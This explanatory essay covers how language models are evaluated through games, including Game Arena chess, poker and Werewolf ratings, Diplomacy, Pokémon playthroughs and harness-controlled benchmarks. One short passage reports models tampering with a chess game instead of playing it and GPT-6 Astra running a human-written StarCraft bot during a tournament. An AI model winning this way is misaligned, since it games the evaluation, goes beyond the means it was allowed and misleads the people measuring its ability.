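Chance is the other difficulty. If one model wins 60 of 100 games, the usual 95% interval for its true win rate is

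0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.6 ± 0.096

or roughly 50% to 70%. In Elo terms, the winner could be anywhere from 3 to 144 points better. With 24 wins in 40 games, the interval widens to 45–75%, and the winner might be the weaker player. Ratings are steadier than single pairings because they pool a model's games against every opponent.

### Chess in Kaggle's Game Arena

Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess knockout between eight general-purpose models. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, each match had up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2, o4-mini and, in the final, Grok 4, each by 4–0. Gemini 2.5 Pro took third place, according to *OpenAI's o3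 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*.

The knockout was mostly for show, since the organisers based their ranking on at least 40 games per pairing that they ran behind the scenes. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives the resulting estimates as 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4 on the human scale. At a gap of 291 points, o3 would be expected to score 84% against Grok 4. If no game were drawn, o3 would sweep a four-game match about half the time, so its 4–0 win in the final added little to the evidence from the longer series.

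*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and gives results for models available in February 2026. In chess, a model receives the list of moves so far and the current position as a line of text. It gets no list of legal moves, no chess engine and no other tools. If it proposes an illegal move, the harness reports only that the move was invalid, and a fourth failure in a row loses the game. Each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour.

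The ban on tools matters because models with access to a computer have found other ways to win. In 2025, researchers found that some models tampered with a chess game instead of playing it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (IBTimes UK, October 2026) reported that Astra had downloaded and run a leading human-written StarCraft bot during a tournament. Winning this way is evidence of resourcefulness but not of skill at StarCraft.

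The table shows results for all three games Game Arena offered at the time. The chess and Werewolf columns give ratings, with the weakest model at zero. The poker column gives winnings in big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 | 124 |
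| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 122 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 39 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | not reported | not reported |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | not reported |

The two leading chess models are too close to rank, since a gap of 28 points predicts a score of 54% for the higher-rated one and their intervals overlap almost completely. The gaps between the higher and lower groups are much larger than the uncertainty.

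Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate every position. The models were about equal in the opening, and the stronger ones gained their advantage in the middle of the game. Weak models such as DeepSeek V3.2 often needed more than ten retries after illegal moves to finish a game, and only 10–20% of those retries came in the first half. A common mistake was leaving their own king in check. These results fit what Pleiss and colleagues found when they compared familiar and unfamiliar positions.

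The models also nearly always chose the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers ran a second tournament that started from 20 popular openings. The ranking hardly changed, which rules out the possibility that the leaders merely knew one opening better. They could still have had a wider knowledge of openings, because all 20 were popular ones.

### How strong the chess is

A rating within a pool of models doesn't show how they would do against people. Game Arena estimates this by having models play Stockfish at several reduced strengths with known ratings, but the estimate becomes unreliable for models outside that range. ChessBenchLLM, another leaderboard, includes opponents with fixed ratings, such as the Maia programs, which imitate human players of particular strengths and have played thousands of games against people on Lichess. ChessBenchLLM gives a player that moves at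 random a rating of 400, the lowest Lichess allows, so the bottom of the scale is partly a convention.

Estimates of the models' chess ratings vary widely. Game Arena rated o3 at 1686, while Kolasani and colleagues rated it at 758, using low reasoning effort and a different harness. On their scale, the average Chess.com player is rated 611 and Magnus Carlsen 2839. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, had an estimated rating of about 1750 in 2023, which would make it better than the winner of the 2025 tournament. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 1869 on a leaderboard listed in Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), but is rated 1315 in Game Arena's latest chess ratings. These numbers may all be correct, but a language model's chess rating is hard to interpret without knowing the opponents, the reasoning effort and the zero point of the scale.

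The same caution applies to Game Arena's chess ratings from November 2026, where Gemini 4 Carbon leads 39 models with 1648. These ratings are on a different scale from the previous year's, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at zero and o3 at 931 instead of 1686. Carbon is 717 points ahead of o3 and should score about 98% against it. If 1686 were an accurate estimate of o3's rating against people, and the gap between the two models were the same size against people, Carbon would be at about 2400, the level of a very strong tournament player. Both are large assumptions. Even at 2400, Carbon would be far behind specialist engines such as Stockfish, which Chessdom reports has passed 3700.

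Language models designed for chess can reach a much higher standard. The Llama model in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, trained on the game, has an estimated rating of 2630. Queen, a model from Princeton University, has a rating of 2697, but it relies on a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) explains that this network reads the board and a small language model turns its judgement into a move and an explanation. The network alone rates 2987. When the researchers removed it, Queen's rating fell to 514 and it lost all 32 of its games. This ablation shows that the chess skill was in the network, though it probably understates what the language model could have learned alone, since Queen had learned to rely on the network.

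### Why poker needs so many hands

In chess, both players see the whole board and the better one usually wins, but a bad poker player with good cards can win for hours. Game Arena uses two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and can combine them with up to five shared cards. The players bet as the shared cards appear, and may bet any amount up to all their chips.

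In one recorded hand, GPT-5 mini held a pair of tens and Claude Sonnet 4.5 held a queen and a four. The tens were ahead until the first three shared cards included a queen, which gave Claude the higher pair. Claude won ten big blinds on the hand, almost twice what Gemini 3 Flash won per 100 hands on average.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by dealing every sequence of 100 hands twice with the players' cards swapped, so each model played both sides of the same deals. They also had each pair of models play 20,000 hands, and each model therefore played about 180,000 in total. Even then, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's winnings runs from 40 to 54 big blinds per 100 hands, or 7 either way. Such margins shrink with the square root of the number of hands. A sample of 3,800 hands, about what each model played in an earlier public tournament called PokerBattle, would have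 left a margin of

7 × √(180,000 / 3,800) ≈ 48

which is slightly more than GPT-5.2's whole advantage. The clear winner of the larger test might well have looked no better than average in the smaller one. For a single match of 100 hands, the margin would be almost 300.

Poker also has a simple baseline, which is to fold every hand. This would lose 75 big blinds per 100 hands on average, because the two players alternate between forced bets of one big blind and half a big blind. GPT-5 mini did worse, losing 95. When acting first, it entered the betting with 98% of its hands. GPT-5.2, which won the most, did so with 92%, so the difference in their results must come mostly from how they played afterwards.

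GPT-5 mini nevertheless won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which lost much less overall. Gemini was the most timid player, folding 44% of its hands when an opponent raised before the shared cards appeared. GPT-5 mini may have profited from this by playing recklessly, which better players punished. Grok 4 won more than half its matches against only three of its nine opponents, but it had the third-highest winnings because it beat weak players by large amounts. A single number for poker strength hides such differences, and a ranking by matches won can differ from one by money won.

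Chess strength did not predict poker strength. For the ten models that played both, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.16, compared with the 0.96 that *GENSTRAT* found between two sets of betting games of the same type. The pattern partly persists in newer models. Gemini 3.1 Pro is seventh of 39 in the November chess ratings and second from last of 28 in poker, although Gemini 3.7 Flash does well in both. Anyone who claims that games measure general strategic ability has to explain why the same model can be among the best at chess and among the worst at poker.

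### Werewolf

Werewolf is played through conversation. In Game Arena's version, eight players receive secret roles. Two are werewolves, and each knows who the other is. The other six are villagers, including a Seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player each night. The werewolves choose a victim every night. By day, the survivors talk and vote on whom to expel. The village wins if it expels both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as villagers.

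Under the usual Werewolf rules, the Seer could announce its role at once, and the Doctor could protect the Seer every night while it found the werewolves. This made much of the conversation unnecessary, so models could have done well by finding this routine instead of by persuading other players. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight roles, the village won 73% of 500 games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues then stopped the Doctor from protecting itself or the same player twice in a row, ruled that a tied vote would expel nobody, and rotated the order of speaking and voting. The village's win rate fell to 57%.

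A player's win rate still depends on which team it lands in. The researchers deal with this by treating the evaluation as a game of its own. One imaginary player chooses a role *r*, and two others choose models *a* and *b*. If *v*(*a*, *r*) is the share of games that model *a* wins in role *r*, the first model's payoff is

*v*(*a*, *r*) − *v*(*b*, *r*)

and the player who chose the role gets the absolute value of the same difference. If one model wins 60% of its games as Seer and another 50%, the payoff is 0.10. The solution gives more weight to roles that separate the models and less to those where everyone does about equally well. In this case the more elaborate method produced the same order as ordinary Elo ratings, which is some reassurance that the ranking doesn't depend on the method.

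The gaps are small. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 mini by 151 points, so it should win about 70% of games when they are on opposite sides. Each player's results also depend on its teammates.

Google reports that its Gemini models could spot contradictions between what other players claimed and how they voted, and use them to build agreement. Google organised the matches and made the winning models, though it also published poker results in which Gemini 3 Pro lost money. The statistics give less support for exceptional deduction. The models identified opponents' roles with about 65% precision almost regardless of how well they played, and nearly all had similar voting records. The researchers explain that models soon settled on a common target and voted with the group to avoid suspicion, so a vote often reflected conformity more than the player's own deduction.

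Results for each role are more useful than a single win rate because they can reveal specific weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did poorly as the Seer, who has to share secret knowledge without becoming the werewolves' next victim, which suggests they have trouble deciding what to disclose.

### Diplomacy before and after general-purpose models

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. They negotiate in private, then secretly write orders that all take effect at once. An army usually needs another's support to dislodge a defender, so players need allies, but the rules allow them to break their promises.

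Meta's Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy in 2022, in an online league where its opponents didn't know it was a machine. Over 40 games, it scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. A planning module separate from Cicero's language model used the board and the conversation to predict what the other players would do, and chose Cicero's moves. The language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan, and filters removed many of the bad ones. Much of the reasoning about other players therefore took place outside the language model.

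*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) used general-purpose models, with no special training in the game, for both planning and negotiation. The model being tested always played France, and six copies of a smaller model, Devstral-Small, played the other powers. Each tested model played 20 games with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Larger models generally scored higher. Between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid.

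Two of the best models, o3 and Kimi K2, also played without negotiation. In those games o3 beat Kimi by 3.1 points on average (*p* = 0.021), but with negotiation its lead was only 0.65 points (*p* = 0.79). The researchers suggest that o3 does better when it has no promises to keep. The evidence for this is weaker than the two *p*-values make it look. The *p*-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 and 2.4 points, so the change in o3's lead, 2.45 points, is smaller than its standard error of about 2.7, and more games could easily show that negotiation made no difference.

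### What beating other models shows about reasoning about others

A player can win at poker without modeling their particular opponent. In two-player poker, game theory provides strategies that cannot lose on average against any opponent, provided the players alternate seats. The program Libratus beat top professionals in 2017 mainly by approximating such a strategy. As with matched pairs in Codenames, players can succeed without the ability that the game seems to require.

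Game Arena's poker format is meant to reward adapting to an opponent. During a match of 100 hands, each model receives the full history, and the harness reveals both players' cards after every hand, including folded ones. Models are prompted to start from sound general play and depart from it to exploit an opponent's habits. Winning a match doesn't show that a model did this. One could test for it by comparing early hands with late ones, or by removing the history and seeing whether winnings fall.

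In games of persuasion, the listener's weaknesses affect the result as much as the speaker's skill. If a werewolf survives because the models in the village believed a poor lie, its survival shows that those models are gullible. In the Diplomacy experiment, a model had only to influence copies of one small model, Devstral-Small, and a style that worked on them might irritate a person. Models may also share ideas about what sounds honest, as they seem to share word associations in Codenames. Neither Cicero nor the newer models show how well a general-purpose model understands the people it talks to. Cicero was tested on people but had a planning module, while the newer models reason for themselves but negotiated only with other models.

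A better design would keep the agent's role fixed and change the listeners, as the GPT-5 experiment with abstract figures did. If a model still succeeded as a werewolf when humans replaced the model villagers, it would be much less plausible that its success depends on exploiting the habits of other models.

### Ten games and 39 models

By November 2026, Game Arena's combined ranking covered ten games, which did not include Werewolf. The games are chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action, poker, Dark Hex, a bargaining game, a version of Codenames called Word Association, and the Coin Game, in which teammates collect coins without talking to each other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains how the ranking works.

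The first problem was cost, because a full set of games between every pair of 39 models would have cost $3.8 million. Many of those games would also have been pointless, since nobody needs 40 games to learn that the best chess model beats the worst. The scheduler therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results so far and calculates its confidence *q* that it has each pair in the right order. Up to a confidence of 0.95 the pair keeps its full quota *T*. Above that, the quota falls to

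(1 − *x*³) × *T*, where *x* = (*q* − 0.95) / 0.05

With a starting quota of 100 games and a confidence of 0.98, *x* is 0.6 and the quota falls to 78. The quota falls to 48 at a confidence of 0.99 and to zero at complete certainty. If later results make the order doubtful again, the quota rises and play resumes.

The shortcut cut the number of games played by 61.7%, from 384,200 to 147,015, and reduced the cost to $1.4 million. Pairs within 40 rating points still used 96% of their quota, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%. A counting error exaggerated the savings in the two team games, but the saving across the other eight was 61.9%. To check whether the shortcut changes the ranking, the researchers applied it to an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played a full set of 6,120 games. It produced almost the same order using 1,462 of them. They have checked this on real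 games only for chess, where luck matters less than in poker.

The second problem was how to combine the games. Poker supplied 29,932 of the results and chess only 8,838, so a simple pool would have made poker more than three times as important. Plomecka and colleagues give each result a weight of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of results in that game, and every game then counts equally. These are the leading models:

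| Model | Combined rating | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 27.7¢ |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 7.2¢ |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 13.2¢ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 14.2¢ |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 24.8¢ |

Carbon's lead of 63 points is statistically clear, but it corresponds to an expected score of only 59% against Argon, which costs about a quarter as much. Carbon has not played poker in this ranking, and it came last out of 39 models in one of the smaller board games. Another tester could reasonably choose something other than equal weighting, but when the researchers tried six other ways of combining the results, at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five each time.

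The third part of the framework is meant to explain the ratings. Fifteen AI researchers judged how much each game requires each of six abilities: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, social reasoning and language. A model's profile scores each ability by how well the model does in the games that require it. In an earlier release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, but Opus scored higher on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and Sol scored higher on the other three.

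These profiles summarize which games a model wins, but it would be a mistake to read them as measurements of the six abilities. Opus has the higher planning score even though Sol is 442 points ahead in chess, the standard example of a planning game. Differences between the profiles may also reflect effort, since each model used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens as the other in the types of game where it did better. The social score may partly reflect a model's compatibility with itself, because each team in Word Association and the Coin Game consists of copies of one model.

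No people took part in these ten games. KradleBench, a Minecraft test from November 2026, included an expert human, who came second overall to GPT-6.2 Astra but won at combat. One expert gives only a rough idea of human ability, and the order of the top two depends on how much combat counts towards the total. But the comparison shows that the best model was still behind a good player at combat, which matches between models could not have shown.

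## Public playthroughs of video games and the effect of the harness

Matches between models produce many games, but the best-known demonstrations of language models at play produce only one. In these, a model works through a long video game on a livestream or in a published recording until it finishes or gets stuck. Such runs are like medical case reports, which describe a single patient. They prove that something can happen and may suggest a cause worth testing, but they can't show how often it happens. If a model finishes a game in its only attempt, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%, and even that range assumes that someone would have published the run if it had failed.

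### Pokémon and its harnesses

Most of the famous runs used Pokémon, a series of role-playing games from Nintendo. The player walks a character across a grid of tiles, catches creatures and trains them to fight. Eight gym leaders each award a badge, and after the last one the player crosses a difficult area called Victory Road to reach the final battles. A player whose creatures all faint "blacks out" and returns to an earlier safe place, so a defeat doesn't end the game. The hard part for a language model is navigating and keeping track of what it has done over thousands of moves.

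David Hershey of Anthropic began Claude Plays Pokémon as a side project in 2024 to see how Claude handled very long tasks. When Engadget published *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, viewers had watched it struggle with Pokémon Red for over a month, and several runs had failed. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby et al., 2026) reports that Claude got through a small part of the game in 35,000 actions. An earlier version had never left the starting location. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made two attempts according to *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al.), then finished Pokémon Blue in about 406 hours, and GPT-5 finished Red in 6,470 steps.

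Hours can't be converted into steps, and the projects define a step differently. The harnesses also gave the models different kinds of help. The table follows Karten and colleagues' description of the versions from mid-2025.

| | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the screen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data from the game | Location, walkable tiles, state of the team | Location, tile colours, money, state of the team | Positions of objects, properties of tiles, where the character can walk |
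| Map | None listed | Small map built by the model | Map markers and a "mental map" |
| Finding a route | Navigation tool | Left to the model | Separate helper agent |
| Other tools | Knowledge base | None listed | Running code, making its own tools |
| Notes | Summaries in files | Goal tracker and notepad | Notepad |

Suppose a fence stands between the character and a shop. An agent with only the screen has to notice the fence, find the gap and count the tiles to it. With a list of walkable tiles, it no longer has to recognise the fence, and with a navigation tool it only has to name the shop. All three harnesses also paused the game while the model chose each move, so it had no time limit.

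The blog post *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* argues that Claude's project is the best test of underlying progress because the other harnesses help significantly more. The table supports this for Gemini, but less clearly for GPT, since Claude had a navigation tool and GPT did not. A list of aids also doesn't show how much each one contributed. Measuring that would require running the models in each other's harnesses.

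Claude's harness also kept changing. Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, and *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* describes the eventual success and the changes to the harness for version 4.7. One change let Claude run away from random battles in fewer steps, which saved space in its limited record of the game as it crossed Victory Road. Claude rarely used a new tool for zooming in on the screen in the critical parts. When a reader asked whether earlier models would do better with the new harness, the reply was that nobody knew for certain, and that Pokémon takes too long and costs too much to be a rigorous benchmark. The runs therefore can't show how much each version of Claude improved on the last.

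The errors are perhaps more informative than the finishing times. Karten and colleagues use the term "panic behavior" for a run of bad moves that starts with a small mistake in a battle and gets worse until the model loses a fight it could have won. Other models filled their notes with errors that misled them later, switched back and forth between goals, stuck to a plan that had failed, or deliberated without acting. None of the mid-2025 harnesses in the table had a component that checked the model's decisions, though some later versions added one.

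By early 2026, several Gemini and GPT models had also finished the later Pokémon games Crystal and Emerald. No open-weight model had finished a Pokémon game by March.

### Playing from the screen alone

Claude Fable 5 then finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with far less help. Anthropic's time-lapse recording, *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision*, shows the model playing from raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or data from inside the game, so the aids that complicated the earlier results can't explain this one.

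Memory can explain some of the model's fluency. The blogger Qingze Hu ran a similar test, described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, and read the model's reasoning. Fable 5 wrote down whom to visit and what to collect 141 turns before it received the item, a parcel for Professor Oak. Later it recognised a minor opponent from his opening line and tried to recall his team, which was not on the screen. Hu attributes half of the model's fluency to memorised walkthroughs. That share is a guess, but the examples clearly show that the model had prior knowledge of the game. It still had to read the screen and carry out the plan, which earlier Claude models had struggled to do even with more tools.

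Hu (2026) shows in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that even a minimal harness can contain advice. The FireRed instructions included a rule for keeping notes and suggestions on how many times to press a button. Hu removed both and ran the model for 2,000 decisions on Sapphire, which is set in another region. The run took 7 hours 11 minutes and cost $93.87, or about 13 seconds and five cents per decision. Fable 5 played faster than it had in FireRed, so it evidently didn't depend on the advice. But it remembered the walkthrough for Sapphire's region as well as it had FireRed's, and because Hu changed the game and the instructions together, the effect of the instructions alone is unknown.

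A better way to deal with memorisation is to keep the same harness and model but switch to an unfamiliar game. For *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu used Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a Chinese translation of a game made by Spanish-speaking fans. General knowledge of Pokémon, such as which creatures are weak against fire, still helps in this game, but a memorised route through FireRed does not. This run also had 2,000 turns, which is enough to observe how a model explores an unfamiliar map but too few to test whether it could finish a game.

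### Portal, Minecraft and a coached Pokémon run

In September 2026 news sites covered a playthrough of Portal, a 3D puzzle game in which the player fires two linked openings onto walls and floors and walks into one and out of the other. Benchmark.pl's *GPT 6 nauczyło się grać w Portala* (2026) reported that GPT-6 had finished the game without human help. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* credits the run to an enthusiast called CozyBlaze and reports 3,336 tool calls. These would have cost $571.18 at list prices, but a $200 subscription covered them.

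Only about two of the 24 hours in the headline were play. According to tbreak's *GPT-6 Astra completes Portal*, the game paused whenever the model was working, and the harness supplied the player's coordinates along with the screenshots. That comes to about two seconds of play and 24 seconds of waiting per model call. The run is good evidence that Astra could solve the puzzles and aim accurately enough when the game paused for each decision. It doesn't show whether the model could have tracked its position without the coordinates, how many earlier attempts failed, or how much it had memorized from the many published solutions.

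Vals AI, a company that tests models, had Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours through ordinary computer controls. According to Tom's Hardware, the model put its most valuable items in a chest, and a Creeper (a monster that explodes) destroyed both the chest and the bed where the character would reappear after dying. Astra discovered the loss later and spent several hours farming potatoes. The article describes this as a "distinctly human lapse in motivation". A more ordinary explanation is that a player who has lost everything needs food. The model may then have kept farming because the routine worked and nothing prompted it to return to the larger goal. One playthrough can't distinguish between these explanations, but someone could test them by restoring the game to just after the explosion and running it many times, with and without a reminder of the goal.

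The run set a record for AI systems in this test. It is not known whether Astra usually makes such a serious mistake. The record also depends on the controls, since Claude later killed the dragon using the automated routines in *LiveCraft*.

Jev, which is not a language model, finished Pokémon Red in under a week, according to its developer. It picks from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends (Downing, 2026, *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*). The headline contrasts Jev with chatbots that "stalled for months", but a language model seems to have helped Jev with the same kind of difficulty. The result doesn't show how often Claude stepped in or how much work went into the list. If the choices at some point were "go to the gym" and "heal the team", whatever produced the list had already done much of the planning. A useful comparison would keep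 Claude as the coach but replace Jev with a program that picks from the same list at random. If that program also finished the game, Jev's decisions would explain little of the original result.

### lmgame-Bench: the same games with and without help

Controlled experiments change only the harness. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) did this with 13 models and six games: Tetris, Sokoban, 2048, Candy Crush, Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can leave them permanently stuck. In 2048 the player slides numbered tiles together, and in Candy Crush they swap sweets to line up matching ones. Super Mario Bros. requires running and jumping through a level. Ace Attorney is a courtroom drama in which a lawyer looks for contradictions in testimony.

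The harness had two main aids, one for perception and one for memory. For the four puzzle games, the perception aid read the board from the game program and listed its contents as text, such as "Box at (2,3)". For Mario and Ace Attorney, OpenAI's o3 described the screen instead. The memory aid gave the model its recent moves and their results, along with lessons that o3 had drawn from them. The table shows scores without and with the aids. Most of o3's scores and all the Ace Attorney scores come from a single run. Most of the others are averages of three runs.

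| Game | Random play | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2.3 | 2 → 8 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 987 | 1,028 → 2,047 | 1,430 → 1,419 | 1,955 → 3,445 |
| Tetris | 10.2 | 14.7 → 14.0 | 13.0 → 16.3 | 31 → 42 |
| 2048 | 100.4 | 70.4 → 106.7 | 114.2 → 113.3 | 128.2 → 128.0 |
| Candy Crush | 116.5 | 59.0 → 147.3 | 126.3 → 484.0 | 106 → 647 |
| Ace Attorney | 0 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 7 | 8 → 16 |

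Among models that accept images, 60% of results beat random play without the aids and 86.7% did with them. In Candy Crush, o3 scored slightly below random play without the aids and more than five times the random score with them. Anyone who saw only the first score would have concluded that o3 couldn't plan a move in the game. The improvement across models was statistically significant in every game except Mario, where results varied widely from run to run.

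The researchers also tested the aids separately in two of the games:

| Model and game | Neither | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, Sokoban | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sokoban | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 2048 | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |
| GPT-4o, 2048 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

In Sokoban, the two reasoning models mainly needed help reading the board. Llama and GPT-4o scored zero even with both aids, so better perception was not enough for them. In 2048, memory greatly improved the weaker models' scores, but only from well below random play to about the level of random play. Random moves averaged 100.4 with a standard deviation of 7.8, so Llama's 106.0 is not evidence of skill. Because o3 wrote the lessons, part of any gain from memory may be due to o3.

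*lmgame-Bench* checks two games for contamination. For Mario, the models had to put shuffled pictures of the first level in order. A few did moderately well, but they weren't consistently the better players. For Ace Attorney, the researchers asked the models to reproduce the game's dialogue and compared the output with fan transcripts. Models whose text was closer to the transcripts played better. This link disappeared when the researchers hid the names, reworded the text and made the models reason explicitly. The ranking then followed the quality of the reasoning. Without those changes, the game would have partly measured how well a model remembered the script. The researchers considered contamination negligible in the other four games because their boards can take so many forms. That is reasonable for 2048, where new tiles appear at random, but less certain for Sokoban, since many of its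 levels have published solutions.

They next compared eight models' game scores with their results on 20 other tests. Sokoban scores correlated with mathematics and coding, Tetris and 2048 with puzzle tests such as Connections, and Ace Attorney with a language test. These pairings are plausible, but eight models is a very small sample. Comparing five games with 20 tests also gives 100 correlations, and about five would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. The researchers also predicted each game's ranking from five groups of tests. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for 2048. Even a close fit is weak evidence of a real connection, because the prediction fits six adjustable numbers (five weights and a constant) to only eight models.

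The training experiment is stronger evidence because it tested the effect of a change. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on a simplified version of either Sokoban or Tetris. The table gives its scores before and after training.

| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, small board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, larger board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
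| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Stacking blocks, text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Stacking blocks, 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| Online shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

Training on one game improved performance on the other and on shopping on a simulated website. The researchers attribute this to spatial reasoning and planning learned from the games. However, Sokoban training more than tripled the score for stacking blocks in the 2D version but did not improve it in the text version. If the model had become better at planning in general, both scores should have risen. It may instead have learned to read grids. The tests also used the same prompt format as the training, so the gains in shopping could partly come from practice at giving a series of properly formatted actions. The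 database score fell, which the researchers describe only as a lack of transfer.

### Fixed rules and a running clock

The PokéAgent Challenge, which Karten and colleagues organised for the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested different Pokémon systems under the same rules. Each agent had to complete a route with 15 milestones in Pokémon Emerald, ending with the defeat of the first gym leader. It received the screen and basic data about its Pokémon, but not the positions of obstacles or the state of puzzles. The game kept running while the agent chose its next action. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six completed the route.

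| Player | Time |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 min |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 min |
| Average human players | 1 h 22 min |
| Fastest team to rely on a language model throughout | 1 h 29 min |
| Deepest, a team using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 h 4 min |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness, average | about 2 h 24 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

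Claude took more than three times as long in one run as in another with the same model and harness, so a livestream of either run would have given a misleading impression. Completion time also depends on both response speed and the quality of decisions. For example, Deepest took three times as long as Heatz but needed 649 actions to Heatz's 1,608.

Without a substantial harness, the models made almost no progress. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed and got stuck in conversations. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's command-line tool also did badly, even with tools for reading the game and finding routes, because they lost track of which milestones they had reached. Karten and colleagues conclude that a harness is "a prerequisite for any progress". Fable 5's later run through FireRed suggests that this was true of the models they tested but not of language models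 in general. The two results aren't fully comparable, though, because the challenge didn't let agents stop the clock.

A second part of the challenge was battles between teams of Pokémon, where systems built on reinforcement learning or search beat those built on language models. The organisers compared the battle scores of 16 language models with their results on 49 other tests and called battling "nearly orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to them. That overstates the finding, because the average correlation was 0.45 in absolute value and the highest was 0.77, which is fairly strong even for the highest of 49. But two underlying factors that accounted for 91% of the variation in the usual tests explained only 27% of the variation in battles, so battling seems to measure something that those tests mostly don't measure.

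Public runs also give every model that finishes a game the same result, so *SpeedrunBench* (2026) scores speed instead, and runs all its models in one harness. To reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue, Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames (about 44 minutes of game time), GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes. Each model's time comes from one run, and Claude's included two blackouts, so the order could change if the runs were repeated.

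In another part of the test, the agent writes the complete list of button presses for a level without watching the game. It replays the list, learns whether and when the character reached the goal, and revises the list up to a fixed number of times. Fujinuma and colleagues gave 11 agents a slow but working solution to the first level of SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Mario. The solution took 9,498 frames, and the best any agent managed was 8,412. Without this example, eight of the agents found solutions that took between 1,844 and 2,405 frames, while the other three never reached the goal. The example therefore gave the three weak agents a way to finish the level, but it held back the other eight, which kept adjusting a slow route when they could have found a better one. Among those eight, whether the experimenters supplied an example affected the frame count far more than which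 model they used.

### Testing the model or testing the system

ARC Prize makes the best argument for a bare test in defending its standard harness, which is that help from the designers would supply part of the ability being tested. If the harness stays plain and unchanged, any rise in scores from one model to the next must come from the models. This makes the FireRed run from screenshots more impressive than earlier runs with navigation tools.

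A test that gives models no help can also be too hard to be informative. VideoGameBench has models play entire games, including Doom and Super Mario Land, and measures how far they get by comparing the screen with images from recorded walkthroughs. Simular's *Co-work play extending computer use to real-time gameplay* gives the top score on VideoGameBench as 0.48%. When the best models score this close to zero, the results barely distinguish between them, and nobody can tell whether they failed to see, plan or react. Newer models would probably get further, but it can take years for a test this hard to become useful.

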